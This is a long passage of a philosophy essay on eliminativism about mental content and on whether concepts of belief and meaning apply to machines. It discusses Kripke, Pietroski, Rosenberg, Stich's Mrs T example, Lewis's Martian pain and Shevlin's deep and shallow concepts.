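Kripke's sceptic concludes that there is no fact about what anyone means. Kripke then offers what he calls a sceptical solution, on which people can still say that Jones means addition by "+", although they do not state a fact about Jones when they say it. They are entitled to say it when his answers agree with theirs often enough for them to treat him as someone who can add.

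The sceptic has made a strong case that some familiar kinds of fact do not fix meaning. He can conclude that nothing fixes it only if he also assumes that facts about meaning must consist of facts of some other kind, and people who take meaning to be basic will reject that assumption. David Lewis responds differently, arguing that some candidate meanings are more natural than others and that this helps determine what people mean. On this view, addition is a better candidate than a function with an arbitrary break at 57, even if both fit everything a speaker has done.

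### Meaning without truth conditions

Chomsky accepts that words have meaning but doubts that they refer. He argues that people refer to things, and that they use words in many different ways to do so. Someone might say that London is so polluted that the authorities should knock it down and rebuild it a hundred miles away. It is hard to think of any one object that has polluted air and would still exist after being demolished and rebuilt elsewhere.

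Pietroski develops this idea in a summary of his book *Conjoining Meanings* in the Croatian Journal of Philosophy (2020). He proposes that the meaning of an expression is an instruction for building a concept. The meaning of "green bottle", for example, is an instruction to fetch one concept with "green", fetch another with "bottle", and join them. The same word can fetch different concepts on different occasions. "Window" can fetch the concept of an opening in a wall, of the glass that fills it, or of a gap in the counter at a bank. So there is no single collection of things that "window" is true of.

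Pietroski wants to explain what speakers can and can't understand a sentence to mean. "The duck is ready to eat" can mean that the duck will do the eating or that someone will eat the duck. "The duck is eager to eat" has only the first meaning, and "The duck is easy to eat" has only the second. English speakers know this without being taught, and he thinks this is because of how human beings put concepts together.

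The main rival to this approach is Donald Davidson's proposal that a theory of when sentences are true could be the core of a theory of what they mean. Pietroski raises several problems for it. He says that his favourite sentence is "My favorite sentence is not true", which would have to be true if and only if it isn't. Sentences with different meanings can also be true in exactly the same circumstances. For example, "Two and two make four" and "Every bachelor is unmarried" are both true whatever happens. He argues that the best way of dealing with either problem makes the other harder.

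His most interesting example involves two chipmunks. Any English speaker can tell that if Alvin chased Theodore around the tree gleefully, then Alvin chased Theodore around the tree. Davidson's followers explain this by reading the sentence as a claim about an event. There was a chase, it went around the tree, and it was gleeful, so there was a chase that went around the tree. Now suppose the chipmunks are running in a circle, each chasing the other, and only Alvin is enjoying it. One could correctly say that Alvin chased Theodore gleefully and that Theodore chased Alvin gleelessly. If there is only one event, it is both gleeful and gleeless.

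A follower of Davidson can reply that there were two chases. Pietroski doubts that such replies work across a wide range of examples. He prefers to keep the analysis but treat it as a description of how speakers build a thought from the sentence, rather than of what would have to exist in the world for the sentence to be true.

Hilary Putnam's Twin Earth example is a well-known argument on the other side. On Twin Earth, a substance called XYZ fills the lakes and looks just like water. Putnam concluded that "water" refers to H2O when people on Earth use it and to XYZ when their twins do, even if the speakers are alike inside, and that reference must therefore be part of meaning. Pietroski grants that "water" can fetch a concept that applies only to H2O, but he denies that it always does. What comes out of his well in New Mexico is water, even though it contains a smaller proportion of H2O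 than Diet Coke does.

Even if these examples are convincing, they don't support eliminativism about content. Pietroski denies that sentences are true or false, but he thinks people use them to build thoughts that are true or false, and he treats concepts as representations with which people think about things. On his view, the applicant can therefore have a true thought that the receptionist is testing her. His theory is also about the languages that human children acquire, which he regards as distinctively human. A machine might have thoughts with truth conditions without having meanings of this kind.

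### The frog and the pellet

Eliminativists who argue that thoughts as well as sentences lack content usually point out that attempts to explain content in scientific terms have failed. Those attempts have trouble explaining how a thought could be mistaken.

When a fly passes in front of a frog, the frog's brain enters a state that makes its tongue shoot out. According to the simplest causal theory, a state represents whatever causes it, so this one represents a fly. But a small dark pellet flicked past the frog causes the same state, so the theory implies that the state represents a fly or a pellet. The frog that swallows the pellet has then made no mistake, and no other creature ever makes one either, because anything that triggers a state is part of what it represents. Kripke's sceptic made a similar point about people who forget to carry when they add, since their dispositions include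 their errors.

A more sophisticated approach, *teleosemantics*, appeals to biological function. A heart has the function of pumping blood even when it fails to do so, because hearts exist today as a result of pumping blood in the past. Similarly, the frog's state might represent what it has the function of detecting. Frogs have this mechanism because it helped their ancestors catch flies, not pellets, so on this view the frog misrepresents the pellet as a fly.

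But in the environment of those ancestors, flies, food and small, dark, moving things were the same objects, so natural selection favoured frogs that snapped at all three. If the function is to detect flies or food, snapping at the pellet is an error. If it is to detect small, dark, moving things, the frog detected the pellet correctly and was unlucky that it wasn't food. Supporters of teleosemantics disagree about which description to choose. Ruth Millikan favours food, because the frog needs food to benefit from snapping, while Karen Neander favours the small, dark, moving thing, because that is what the frog's visual system responds to.

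There may be no precise answer for frogs, but creatures that, unlike frogs, examine what they have swallowed and revise their opinion of it may have states with more definite content. Even if nobody has explained content in terms of causes and functions, it follows that there is no content only if everything real has an explanation of this kind. Devitt (1990), in *Transcendentalism About Content*, believes in truth and reference, and he says that believers should be very worried about how hard it is proving to explain them naturalistically. He still thinks the evidence strongly favours content, because so much of common sense and science depends on it.

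### Rosenberg's case for elimination

Rosenberg (2022), in *How to be an Eliminativist*, draws the opposite conclusion. He thinks teleosemantics came close to explaining content but failed, and that its supporters misunderstood what they had achieved. In his view, they had discovered how selection and learning produce brain processes that seem to an observer to have content.

He combines this with evidence about how rats find their way. Some cells near a rat's hippocampus fire in patterns that depend on the size and shape of its surroundings, and others fire in patterns that depend on its speed and direction. Cells in the hippocampus combine these signals, and neuroscientists can tell where the rat is from the firing of these cells. By also recording from other regions, they can predict which path it will take. Only the order and strength of the firing matter at any stage. Rosenberg thinks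 none of this activity is about anything, and since human brains contain the same types of neuron in a similar arrangement, he concludes that people have no beliefs either.

Neuroscientists do say that these cells "represent" the rat's location. Rosenberg replies that they use the word in a special sense, which the philosopher Nicholas Shea has analysed. Roughly, Shea holds that a state represents something if it correlates with that thing or resembles it in structure, and if this relation explains how the animal reliably succeeds at some task. Shea sets aside several features of ordinary belief, including consciousness and a role in giving reasons to other people. Rosenberg takes this as a tacit admission that neuroscience provides no basis for belief.

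The evidence supports much less than Rosenberg concludes from it. He writes that the neural processes do "exactly what beliefs do for the subject, without being anything like beliefs". A functionalist would say a state that does exactly what a belief does *is* a belief. Shea himself speaks of the "content" of the states he analyses, so the disagreement resembles the choice between redescribing something, as physicists did with light, and giving it up, as people did with demons. Even if a rat's sense of place works as Rosenberg says, the belief that Paris is the capital of France may work differently.

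The obvious objection is that people can tell by introspection that their thoughts are about things. Rosenberg discusses an example from Terence Horgan and John Tienson, the string "dogs dogs dog dog dogs". It sounds like noise until one notices that "dog" can be a verb meaning to follow, and then it seems to mean that dogs followed by other dogs also follow dogs. Horgan and Tienson think the second experience has content that the first lacked. Rosenberg thinks only the mental images have changed, and the impression of content is an illusion. An illusion is ordinarily an experience that misrepresents things, which would itself require content, so he has to redefine "illusion" as a kind of behaviour that doesn't match the environment.

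If thoughts have no content, it is hard to see how speech could have any. On John Searle's view, marks and noises get their meaning from the minds of the people who use them. Some philosophers think that mental content depends on linguistic content instead, as *Content, Mental* notes, but if the eliminativist's arguments are sound, there is no linguistic content either. Rosenberg quotes Paul Boghossian's observation that the best arguments against content in the mind have little to do with the mind, and would work equally well against content in language. Rosenberg accepts this, so his view implies that the sentences in his own paper have no content.

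### The charge of self-refutation

Many philosophers think that this makes eliminativism absurd. Devitt sets out the simplest form of the objection:

1. An eliminativist says, and means it, that beliefs do not exist.
2. Anyone who says something and means it believes it, so she has at least one belief.
3. Her position therefore commits her to the existence of the very thing she denies.
4. The position is therefore incoherent.

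One can make the same objection about assertion. To assert something is to put forward a content as true. If nothing has content, nobody has ever asserted anything, including the claim that nothing has content.

Boghossian (1990) gives a more careful version in *The Status of Content*. He says that someone who denies that a certain kind of property exists has two options for sentences that seem to ascribe it. She can say that they are all mistaken, as an atheist says of "God is angry", or that they don't state facts, as some philosophers say of "Stealing is wrong". He argues that neither option is available to someone who denies that anything has content.

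The first option leads to a contradiction if having content requires having a truth condition. The eliminativist has to say that every sentence of the form "S has a truth condition" is false. But Parent (2024) explains in *Ontology After Folk Psychology* that a false sentence is one whose truth condition is not met. So those sentences have truth conditions, and any sentence that says so is true.

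Wright (1993), in *Eliminative Materialism: Going Concern or Passing Fancy?*, sets out the argument against the second option. In outline:

1. If statements about truth conditions don't state facts, then having a certain truth condition is not a real property of a sentence.
2. Whether a sentence is true depends partly on what its truth condition is. So being true is not a real property either.
3. But statements about truth conditions are meaningful and grammatical. To say that they nevertheless can't be true or false, one has to treat truth as a real property that meaningful, grammatical statements can lack.
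4. So truth both is and is not a real property.

### What the replies achieve

Churchland answered the simple version in 1981 by imagining someone who defends vital spirit, the substance that supposedly makes things alive. This person argues that anyone who denies the existence of vital spirit must have none herself, so she must be dead and can't be asserting anything. The argument assumes that being alive requires vital spirit, which the opponent denies. In the same way, the argument that an eliminativist must believe what she says assumes that sincere speech requires belief, which she denies.

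The comparison with vital spirit answers the charge of incoherence, but it is otherwise less helpful to eliminativists. Biologists who gave up vital spirit could explain in some detail how living things work without it. Devitt thinks that eliminativists need a similar account of what people are doing when they talk, and that none has come close to providing one. He thinks this makes eliminativism implausible, and that the charge of self-refutation adds nothing to that criticism.

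Devitt makes the same complaint about Boghossian's careful version. An eliminativist who rejects truth and falsity will not call any sentence false. She will say that sentences about content have some other defect, which Devitt labels "B", for "bad". Her own theory will have to describe that defect.

The eliminativist can also keep a thinner notion of truth. On a *deflationary* view, calling a sentence true is a way of asserting it, and doesn't ascribe any property that could explain how language works. The word "true" is still useful, since someone who has forgotten what Goldbach's Conjecture says can endorse it by saying that it is true. The eliminativist can then call "S has a truth condition" false, using "false" in the deflationary sense and "truth condition" in its full, explanatory sense. She is only denying that S has a truth condition of that kind, so she doesn't contradict herself.

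Wright offers a similar defence to someone who thinks that statements about meaning don't state facts. She should call statements "true" if they describe reality, and "correct" if they don't but people may still properly assert them. Statements about meaning, including statements about which sentences can be true, are then at best correct. Her own view is one of these statements, so it too is at best correct. Wright suspects that merely correct opinions, like opinions about what is funny, lack a certain kind of force. If so, no argument could give her view that force. Barrio (1996), in *Trascendentalismo, contenido semático y verdad*, also thinks the argument fails, and finds no contradiction in applying truth to sentences about meaning and mind.

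These replies leave the eliminativist needing a replacement for assertion and truth. Parent suggests that a speaker *affirms* a sentence if she is disposed to utter it in "Normal" conditions. He takes this term from Millikan, who uses it for the conditions that explain why something persists, even if they are rare. Most sperm never fertilise an egg, but sperm exist because some do. Similarly, people might use a certain sentence mostly to lie, while the sentence stays in use because it sometimes helps listeners. An eliminativist can affirm "There are no beliefs" in this sense without believing it.

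Rosenberg proposes a replacement for truth. He uses "eurt" ("true" backwards) for the unknown property that explains why some theories predict well and keep improving, and "eslaf" ("false" backwards) for the property that explains why others don't. He thinks scientists and philosophers should try to discover what these properties are. He would gladly accept a coherent account of truth and falsity if someone produced one.

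The proposal is consistent, but so far "eurt" is little more than a name for whatever will solve the problem. A successful prediction is ordinarily one that comes true, so an account of eurt would have to explain, without using the notion of truth, how a theory's sentences match what instruments and observers record. The better the account did this, the harder it would be to distinguish from a theory of truth. Eliminativists might then have explained content rather than eliminated it.

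*Mental fictionalism*, which treats talk about the mind as a kind of story, lets eliminativists go on speaking in the ordinary way. People accept "Santa Claus wears a red suit" as true, meaning that this is how the story goes. Parent recommends that eliminativists use sentences about the mind in the same way, where they can't practically do without them. "The applicant believes that the receptionist is testing her" is then true if it follows from the folk theory together with the facts of the case. To avoid relying on meaning, Parent treats "follows from" as a matter of formal derivation, which a computer could carry out on strings of symbols. Outside these contexts, the eliminativist can still say that there are no beliefs. (Parent is himself closer to agnostic, and offers this on the eliminativist's behalf.)

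He thinks fictionalism solves a problem that deflationary truth creates. Eliminativists want to say that neuroscience is really true and folk psychology isn't. But if truth is deflationary everywhere, "This synapse contains GABA" and "Amy Schumer is funny" are true in the same thin sense. Fictionalism restores some of the contrast, since the sentence about the synapse is true just if the synapse contains GABA, whereas the sentence about the applicant is true only because of what follows from a story.

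Parent accepts that his eliminativist can't say that neuroscience describes reality in any stronger sense, so she can't be a full realist about anything. This is a serious drawback, because eliminativists usually give up beliefs out of confidence that neuroscience describes what is really there. Rosenberg insists that an eliminativist must be a realist about science, so he warns against relying on deflationary truth. But his way of escaping the charge of incoherence is less developed than Parent's, because he has yet to say what eurt is.

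### Why the charge does not reach the parochialist

Any force the charge of self-refutation has comes from the eliminativist's claim that nothing has content, including her own words. The charge does not apply to a parochialist about content, who says that human thoughts and sentences have content but the states of machines do not. Since she is human, her own view implies that this statement has content and can be true. Parent mentions a possible "selective" eliminativist, who would allow that some sentences represent things, and objects that this would only give representation "a narrower scope", which is an accurate description of parochialism.

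The same is true if a machine prints the sentence "Nothing that a machine prints has any meaning". On the parochialist's view, the machine has not asserted anything, so it has not contradicted itself. A person who says the same words aloud has made an assertion about machines. The charge of self-contradiction doesn't help the universalist either. Even if it proved that anyone who asserts something has thoughts with content, it would not show whether the machine had asserted anything.

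However, the parochialist can't borrow the eliminativist's arguments. She might say that "The soil is dry" means nothing in the greenhouse program because several interpretations fit everything the program does. The sentence could refer to the soil, for instance, or only to the reading on a sensor. But Quine and Kripke's sceptic make the same argument about people, and the doubt about what the frog's state represents arises for any creature whose brain evolved by natural selection. If rival interpretations are enough to deprive the program of content, they deprive her own words of it too, and she has to accept Rosenberg's eliminativism. To avoid this, she has to find something that settles what human words and thoughts are about and that machines lack.

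## Limiting human concepts to human beings

A parochialist can appeal to how people describe one another's beliefs. Stich argued in 1983 that people do this by comparing others' beliefs with their own, and the comparison gets harder as the subject becomes less like the speaker. A parochialist who takes this approach may not need to find something that gives human thoughts their content and that machines lack.

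### Describing a belief by comparison

According to Stich in *A Content Theory of Belief*, someone who says "Andrea believes that lead floats on mercury" is claiming that Andrea has a belief and putting on a very short play to show which one. In the play, the speaker says "Lead floats on mercury" as if she meant it. Stich compares this to saying that a boy "went like that" and then making a rude gesture.

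On Stich's account, "S believes that p" means roughly that S is in a state similar to the one that would normally lead the speaker to say "p" sincerely. Stich chose similarity over sameness because beliefs can differ by degrees. A child who can recite "E = mc²" may gradually come to share a physicist's belief, but there is no moment at which the two beliefs become the same. Judgments of similarity also depend on the conversation. In 1983, people discussing climate would have said that the Soviet Union was more like Canada than like Cuba, but people discussing politics would have said it was more like Cuba.

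Stich thinks people mainly consider three kinds of similarity between beliefs:

- Causal pattern. Two beliefs are alike in this way if similar experiences would produce them and they would lead to similar further thoughts and behaviour.
- Surrounding beliefs. Boris and Marie both say "Abstract art is bourgeois", but they have very different ideas about what abstract art is. In a conversation about art, this makes their beliefs less alike.
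- Reference. Tom, a modern American, and Dick, a Victorian Englishman, both say "Ike was a politician". Tom is talking about Dwight Eisenhower and Dick about someone called Reginald Angell-James, so most people would say that they have different beliefs.

This account may explain why people can talk about each other's thoughts without answering Quine or Kripke's sceptic. A customer can show a decorator a paint chip and ask for a wall of that colour without knowing what gives the chip its colour. Similarly, a speaker can offer her own state as a sample without knowing what makes it about rabbits rather than parts of rabbits. The sceptic can still ask what the sample means, so the account doesn't refute him. But the account helps explain the parochialist's position, because a sample is useful only for describing things that resemble it.

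### Mrs T

Stich's main example is Mrs T, who worked for his family when he was a child. He tells her story in *Some Evidence Against Narrow Causal Accounts of Belief*, another chapter of the 1983 book. Mrs T followed politics closely as a young woman, and the assassination of President William McKinley in 1901 shocked her deeply. In her seventies she began to lose her memory. At first she forgot where she had left her knitting, and later she could not say who George Washington was.

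A few weeks before she died, someone asked her what had happened to McKinley, and she said he was assassinated. But she didn't know whether he was alive or dead. She couldn't say what an assassination was, what dying was, or whether she had died. When asked about McKinley again, she gave the same answer.

Almost everyone Stich asked said that by then Mrs T no longer believed that McKinley was assassinated. To simplify the example, Stich supposes that her illness affected only her memory, not her reasoning. The state that made her say "McKinley was assassinated" would then still work as it always had, and if a doctor had restored her other memories, it would have combined with them in the usual way. But she had lost nearly all her related beliefs.

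Stich then imagines Mrs T, at the same stage of her illness, watching her husband receive what look like painful electric shocks. An experimenter tells her that the red button will stop the shocks if McKinley was assassinated, and that the green button will stop them if he wasn't. She rushes to press the red button. It is natural to say that she does so *because* she believes that McKinley was assassinated. Her state is the same in both stories, but the second draws attention to what that state leads her to do, so the loss of her other beliefs seems less important.

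The greenhouse program, which opens a valve when its list of sentences includes "The soil is dry", is in a similar position. Apart from a few conditionals about valves, it has no information about soil or dryness. "It believed the soil was dry" seems a reasonable answer to a visitor who asks why the valve opened, but it starts to sound wrong if she then asks whether the program knows what soil is. Stich's account explains both reactions without a special rule for machines.

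### How ascription fades

When people describe someone else's beliefs, they tolerate some differences from themselves much better than other differences. They describe blind people's beliefs in the same words as their own, although blind people form many of those beliefs differently. They are less tolerant of differences in reasoning. Stich imagines a series of people called Dave, each drawing stranger inferences than the one before, and finds himself steadily less willing to describe their beliefs in ordinary English. He also mentions a real patient who insisted that he was Jesus Christ and that he was a heap of dung, and it is hard to say what that man believed.

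A subject can also reason well and have very unfamiliar beliefs. The anthropologist E. E. Evans-Pritchard reported that the Nuer people believe that a cucumber they use in certain sacrifices is an ox. To test this report, an English speaker has to imagine sincerely saying "This cucumber is an ox". If she imagines that she has lost her mind, she is imagining someone as confused as the last of the Daves, whose beliefs English sentences no longer describe well. If she instead imagines having a whole system of beliefs in which the statement makes sense, those beliefs are so different from her own that her sentence again seems a poor description of the belief.

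Stich concludes that people are drawn both to the judgment that the Nuer believe the cucumber is an ox and to the incompatible judgment that no English sentence captures what they believe. He thinks folk psychology runs into this problem because people developed it for everyday dealings with others like themselves and had no need for it to handle other cases. Anthropologists get around the difficulty by using the native words and explaining at length how the beliefs fit together.

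This is good evidence that people can lose the ability to finish the sentence "She believes that ...", but much weaker evidence that she has no beliefs. On Stich's account, having beliefs requires only a certain organisation, in which perception produces some beliefs, inference produces others, and beliefs combine with desires to guide action. A creature could be organised this way even if no English sentence described any of its beliefs.

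Davidson disagreed. He argued that if we can't translate a creature's utterances or say what it believes, we have no reason to think it has beliefs. Stich describes a reply to this. Imagine a line of people, each of whom thinks much like the next, with ourselves at one end and someone completely baffling at the other. There is no obvious place along the line for beliefs to disappear. The person at the far end might even be one of our own descendants, with a better science than ours, and it would be "perverse parochialism" to deny that she has a way of thinking about the world. This seems right to me as a point about the range of the concept, though it

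 leaves open whether a mind could be too different from ours in its basic organisation to have beliefs.

Stich's account limits how we can describe a creature's beliefs much more than whether it can have them. It also takes the speaker as the standard of comparison, and the speaker need not be human. A Martian who described beliefs this way would compare everyone with Martians.

Measuring something by a human standard also does not confine it to humans. The dissertation *How Beliefs Are Like Colors* defends the view that to believe something is to live in a pattern that someone who attributes beliefs would identify as believing it. Its examples of believers include Anouk, a cat who believes that it is dinner time. The comparison with colours is helpful because what counts as red plausibly depends on human eyesight, but this does not prevent Mars from being red.

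### From parochialism to elimination

Stich used his account to argue that scientists should stop using the ordinary concept of belief. In outline:

1. Psychologists want generalisations that cover every subject whose behaviour has the same explanation.
2. Whether a subject counts as believing that p depends partly on how similar she is to the speaker, and on what the conversation is about.
3. So generalisations about those who believe that p will leave out some subjects whose behaviour has the same explanation.
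4. So psychologists should classify mental states in some other way.

Mrs T illustrates the third step. If her reasoning was intact, the same inner process would explain why she pressed the red button both before and after her memory failed. But a law about people who believe that McKinley was assassinated might apply to her only before it failed. *Syntax, Content, and Functionalism* (Aydede, 1998) calls this problem "parochialism" and lists others whom such laws would not cover on Stich's view, including children, people from unfamiliar cultures and the higher animals.

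One might object that plenty of good science covers a limited range of subjects, as human medicine covers a single species. A temperature of 38.5°C is a fever in an adult human and normal in a dog, but that doesn't mean doctors should give up the concept of fever or use one standard for every animal. If belief were limited to humans in the same way, psychologists could just study human beliefs.

This is a good reply to anyone who thinks a scientific concept has to apply everywhere, but it doesn't fully answer Stich. Medicine covers every human being, whereas the limit he describes excludes Mrs T, who was human, and changes with the speaker. Suppose doctors said that a patient had a fever when she felt much hotter than the doctor. Two doctors could then examine the same patient and correctly reach different conclusions, so it would be better for them to use a thermometer. Stich thinks the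 ordinary concept of belief is relative to the observer in the same way, and his case for dropping it from science depends on that relativity rather than on the concept being limited to humans.

Even this may be less damaging than it looks. In his later replies to critics, Stich is puzzled that several branches of psychology do so well with a concept that can group together states of Einstein, a brain-damaged person and a dog. Perhaps they do well because an experiment fixes the context. A psychologist studying where a child will look for a toy can ignore most of what the child believes about toys, and so can anyone who repeats the experiment.

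Stich wanted psychologists to classify mental states instead by their causal patterns alone, ignoring what the states are about. Aydede argues that this would be just as vague and just as relative to the observer. No two people reason in exactly the same way, so if states had to have identical causal patterns to count as the same, two people would hardly ever be in the same state. If similar patterns were enough, psychologists would again have to decide how similar, and in what respects.

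Fodor shows that someone can accept the fourth step and still hold that beliefs exist. Stich (2011) points out in *Narrow Content Meets Fat Syntax* that Fodor agrees psychologists can't build a respectable science on beliefs as common sense sorts them. Fodor instead sorts them by a technical notion of content, which Tom and Dick could share even though they are talking about different men. Stich also says that his official thesis about science does not imply that there are no beliefs. The ordinary concept of belief might be like "weed", which applies to real things without being a scientific category, rather than like "demon", which applies to nothing.

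It would also be odd for this argument to end in global eliminativism, because it begins with comparisons that succeed. Mrs T's younger self believed that McKinley was assassinated, and so did her neighbours. To show that nobody believes anything, an eliminativist would have to find something wrong with the sample itself. Stich says that folk psychology assumes a common kind of inner process behind most sincere assertions. If neuroscientists discovered that no such process exists, the comparison would fail even between two very similar people. But this would be a discovery about human brains, and it would not depend on how machines, animals or people in other cultures differ from us.

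### Pain in humans and Martians

Jaegwon Kim (1992) discusses a similar problem about pain in *Multiple Realization and the Metaphysics of Reduction*. He compares pain to jade, which turned out to be two different minerals, jadeite and nephrite. If all the samples geologists have tested are jadeite, their results give no reason to expect the same of nephrite. Similarly, if pain is one kind of physical state in humans and another in Martians, experiments on humans may show little about pain in Martians. Kim concludes that scientists should look for separate laws about human pain and Martian pain.

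Kim's approach is an alternative to Stich's fourth step. If a category is not general enough for science, scientists can divide it up instead of throwing it away. Applied to belief, this approach would allow a science of human belief, but it would also give psychologists reason not to assume that what they learn about people holds for machines.

David Lewis's *Mad Pain and Martian Pain* (1980) describes a madman and a Martian who both feel pain. Moderate exercise on an empty stomach causes the madman's pain, which makes him think about mathematics, cross his legs and snap his fingers. He doesn't want to get rid of it. The Martian's pain has the usual causes and effects, but he has no neurons like ours. When someone pinches him, he groans, and small cavities in his feet inflate.

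Lewis wants to say that the madman and the Martian are both in pain. He proposes that a creature is in pain if it is in the state that typically plays the role of pain in the appropriate population. The madman is human, and he is in the state that plays this role in most humans. The Martian is in the state that plays it in Martians. The word "pain" works rather like "fever" in that it expresses one concept but picks out a different state in each group.

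It is hard to say which population is appropriate. Lewis thinks a population is more appropriate if it is ours, if the creature belongs to it and is not exceptional in it, and if it is a natural kind such as a species. These considerations can conflict, and they are even harder to apply to software. We might group the greenhouse program with its exact copies, with its earlier versions, or with every program that controls a valve. If one of its states played an unusual role, what we call that state could depend on which group we chose.

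In *Troubles with Functionalism*, Ned Block (1978) argues that functionalist theories of mind face a dilemma. A theory that requires a close likeness to human beings is *chauvinist*, because it denies mental states to creatures that have them, while a theory that requires less is *liberal*, because it ascribes mental states to things that have none. Block imagines the people of China using radios to imitate a single brain for an hour. Each person does the job of a neuron, and the system is connected to an artificial body. Some functionalist theories imply that this system has a mind of its own, which Block finds very hard to accept.

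Block also doubts that functionalists can describe a mind's inputs and outputs without either excluding some minds or including things that have none. If they mention nerve impulses or the movements of arms and legs, they rule out creatures that have neither. If they describe inputs and outputs abstractly enough to include every possible mind, a national economy might count as having a mind if someone rich enough manipulated it into the right pattern.

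Stich's account partly avoids this dilemma, because the likeness it requires varies from one conversation to another. But it gives no answer to someone who asks whether a machine *really* believes that the soil is dry, apart from any particular purpose. Some people will see this as a weakness of the account, and others will conclude that the question has no answer.

### Four ways a concept can fail to carry over

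When people say that a human concept doesn't carry over to other kinds of mind, they may mean any of the following:

- It is *false* of everything outside its home domain. No spider has a broken rib, because spiders don't have ribs.
- It is *indeterminate* there. Noon is when the sun is highest, but at the South Pole in summer the sun stays at almost the same height all day. The ordinary meaning of "noon" doesn't settle when it is noon there.
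- It is *true but unhelpful*. A whale is bigger than a breadbox, but marine biologists have better ways to describe its size.
- It picks out a *different state in each population*, as "fever" does in humans and dogs.

To limit a concept's range, one must claim that applying it outside its home domain produces false or indeterminate statements. A universalist can agree that "The greenhouse program believes that the soil is dry" is true but less informative to an engineer than the program's log. She can also agree with Lewis that one concept picks out different states in different creatures.

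To show that all sentences attributing beliefs to machines are false, a parochialist needs a requirement for belief that no machine could meet. Stich's account doesn't supply one, since the organisation it requires isn't specifically human. The claim that these sentences are indeterminate is easier to defend, because it requires only that people have never had to settle how the word "belief" applies to machines. It fits what Stich says about the Nuer, and it would explain why competent speakers who know all the facts about a machine can still disagree about whether it has beliefs.

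But a concept can apply determinately to cases that nobody considered when it was new. People once used "moon" for a single object, but after Galileo saw four objects circling Jupiter, it soon seemed obvious that they were moons too. It is hard to say whether the old concept already covered them or astronomers introduced a successor concept. A parochialist who claims it is indeterminate whether machines have beliefs has to explain why that question is more like whether it is noon at the South Pole than whether Jupiter has moons.

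### Where the boundary falls

Animals are a good test of any proposed boundary. Stich describes a dog, Fido, who chases a squirrel and barks at the foot of a tree. It seems obvious that Fido believes the squirrel is in the tree. But he might have behaved the same way if he had chased a machine that looked and smelled like a squirrel, and he doesn't know that squirrels are animals, or how animals differ from plants. Perhaps he believes only that there is a furrel in the tree, where "furrel" is Stich's word for anything that Fido treats as a squirrel.

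Stich (1979), in *Do Animals Have Beliefs?*, concluded that the question in his title was moot. By 1983 he thought that "Fido believes that the squirrel is in the tree" is true in a conversation where people only want to know why Fido is barking, but false in one where they care about exactly how Fido thinks of squirrels.

Newen and Starzak (2022), in *How to ascribe beliefs to animals*, reject this kind of argument against animal belief because they think it makes human belief seem more intellectual than it is, and so sets too high a standard for animals. One of Stich's own examples supports them. He believes that wallabies are marsupials, although he can't tell a wallaby from other animals that look a bit like kangaroos. Unlike Fido, he can rely on other English speakers to fix what "wallaby" refers to. But this difference concerns language and gives us little reason to doubt that Fido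 has some belief about what is in the tree.

Infants make it even harder to draw the line around human beings. They have no language either, and they know even less about squirrels than Fido does. A parochialist who denies that dogs have beliefs because they can't speak has to say the same of infants. If she includes infants because they are human, she needs to explain why belonging to a species matters so much to having a belief. She might answer that infants will grow into speakers, but this is a reason to think that they will have beliefs later, not that they have them now.

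The context-dependence that Stich describes also makes prejudice easy to disguise. The philosopher John Haugeland, for example, argued that computers don't really understand stories because they have no sense of themselves as lasting individuals. Stich finds this argument tempting, but he says that's because Haugeland chose situations involving guilt, embarrassment and threats to one's self-image, where having such a sense of self matters most. Someone who wanted the opposite conclusion could choose situations where it hardly matters.

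A fair test for prejudice against machines is whether people would deny a belief to a human being for the same reason. They accept that blind people have beliefs about red things, so a machine's lack of eyes is a poor reason to deny that it has such beliefs. But most people deny that Mrs T believed McKinley was assassinated once they learn how little else she remembered. So they aren't necessarily prejudiced against machines if they deny that the greenhouse program's isolated sentence about soil is a belief.

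This test depends on people's intuitions, and Stich came to doubt his method of collecting them. He had relied on his own judgments and those of a few colleagues and graduate students. He later cited evidence that the intuitions of philosophers, who are mostly white, Western and male, often differ from other people's. If so, the "we" in "what we would say" may not include all humans, and a boundary based on it could mainly reflect how philosophers talk.

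### Deep and shallow concepts

Parochialism could also be right about some mental concepts and wrong about others. Shevlin's *Three frameworks for AI mentality* distinguishes *deep* folk concepts, which depend on how a state comes about inside a creature, from *shallow* ones, which depend mostly on what the state does.

His clearest example of a deep concept is mental imagery. By some estimates, about 4 per cent of people have aphantasia, meaning they report little or no ability to picture things in their minds. They can still do tasks that other people do with mental images, such as judging how an object would look if rotated, though they tend to be slower and more accurate. We say that they do these tasks without mental imagery, rather than with an unusual kind of it, because the concept includes something about the method as well as the result.

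Shevlin thinks nausea is also deep, since it involves particular bodily processes, and that machines are unlikely to have it unless they closely reproduce them. He considers boredom shallower, since a machine might count as bored if it had less stimulation than it preferred, whatever it was made of. He treats belief and desire as shallow.

He treats pain as deep, which puts him at odds with Lewis. Lewis would say the Martian is in pain because the cavities in his feet have the right causes and effects. Someone who thinks pain is deep may reply that the Martian's state has the causes and effects of pain but isn't pain. Most people would probably side with Lewis if they saw the Martian groaning, but this may be because they assume that his experience feels like theirs.

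One objection is that the whole distinction is only about words. The computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra wrote that asking whether a computer can think is no more interesting than asking whether a submarine can swim. English speakers say that aeroplanes fly but not that submarines swim, and this doesn't matter to the study of fluids. Russian speakers use the same verb for swimmers and ships. Shevlin largely accepts the objection but points out that people care about the ordinary concepts. Someone who asks whether her AI companion understands her may not be satisfied with a technical report on how it works. The objection is still a useful warning that a machine may lack a deep state yet do everything people wanted from it.

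Reference doesn't fit neatly into either group, because it depends on things outside the creature. Stich borrows an example from Fodor in which one program simulates the Six Day War and another simulates a game of chess. By coincidence, the two programs are identical once a computer has translated them into its own code, so a machine running one goes through exactly the same steps as a machine running the other. Nothing inside the machine settles whether its symbols refer to tanks or to bishops. A parochialist about reference therefore has to look at a machine's history and surroundings, and at how people use it. (Whether the facts that settle reference could themselves be different for different kinds of creature is a further question.)

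Belief seems shallow in most ways, but perhaps not all. If Clouseau's belief about the hotel has to be separate from his belief about the train, as Ramsey and colleagues claim, then how a machine stores information could prevent it from having beliefs. Even if belief is shallow, it requires connections to other beliefs. Mrs T lost her belief about McKinley because she lost the other beliefs that had given it a place in her thinking, and this would be so whether her memories were in neurons or on paper. If belief is shallow, what machines are made of can't rule out their having beliefs, so a parochialist has to show that their states could never be connected to one another and to the world in the ways that human beliefs are.

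## Whether every agent must have beliefs and desires

Universalists think no parochialist could ever show this, because anything that acts must have beliefs and desires. One argument for their view starts from what an action is. The job applicant is acting when she smiles at the receptionist but not when she sneezes. On Davidson's account, the difference is that she smiles for a reason, which consists of something she wants and a belief about how to get it. Since an agent is something that acts, every agent has beliefs and desires.

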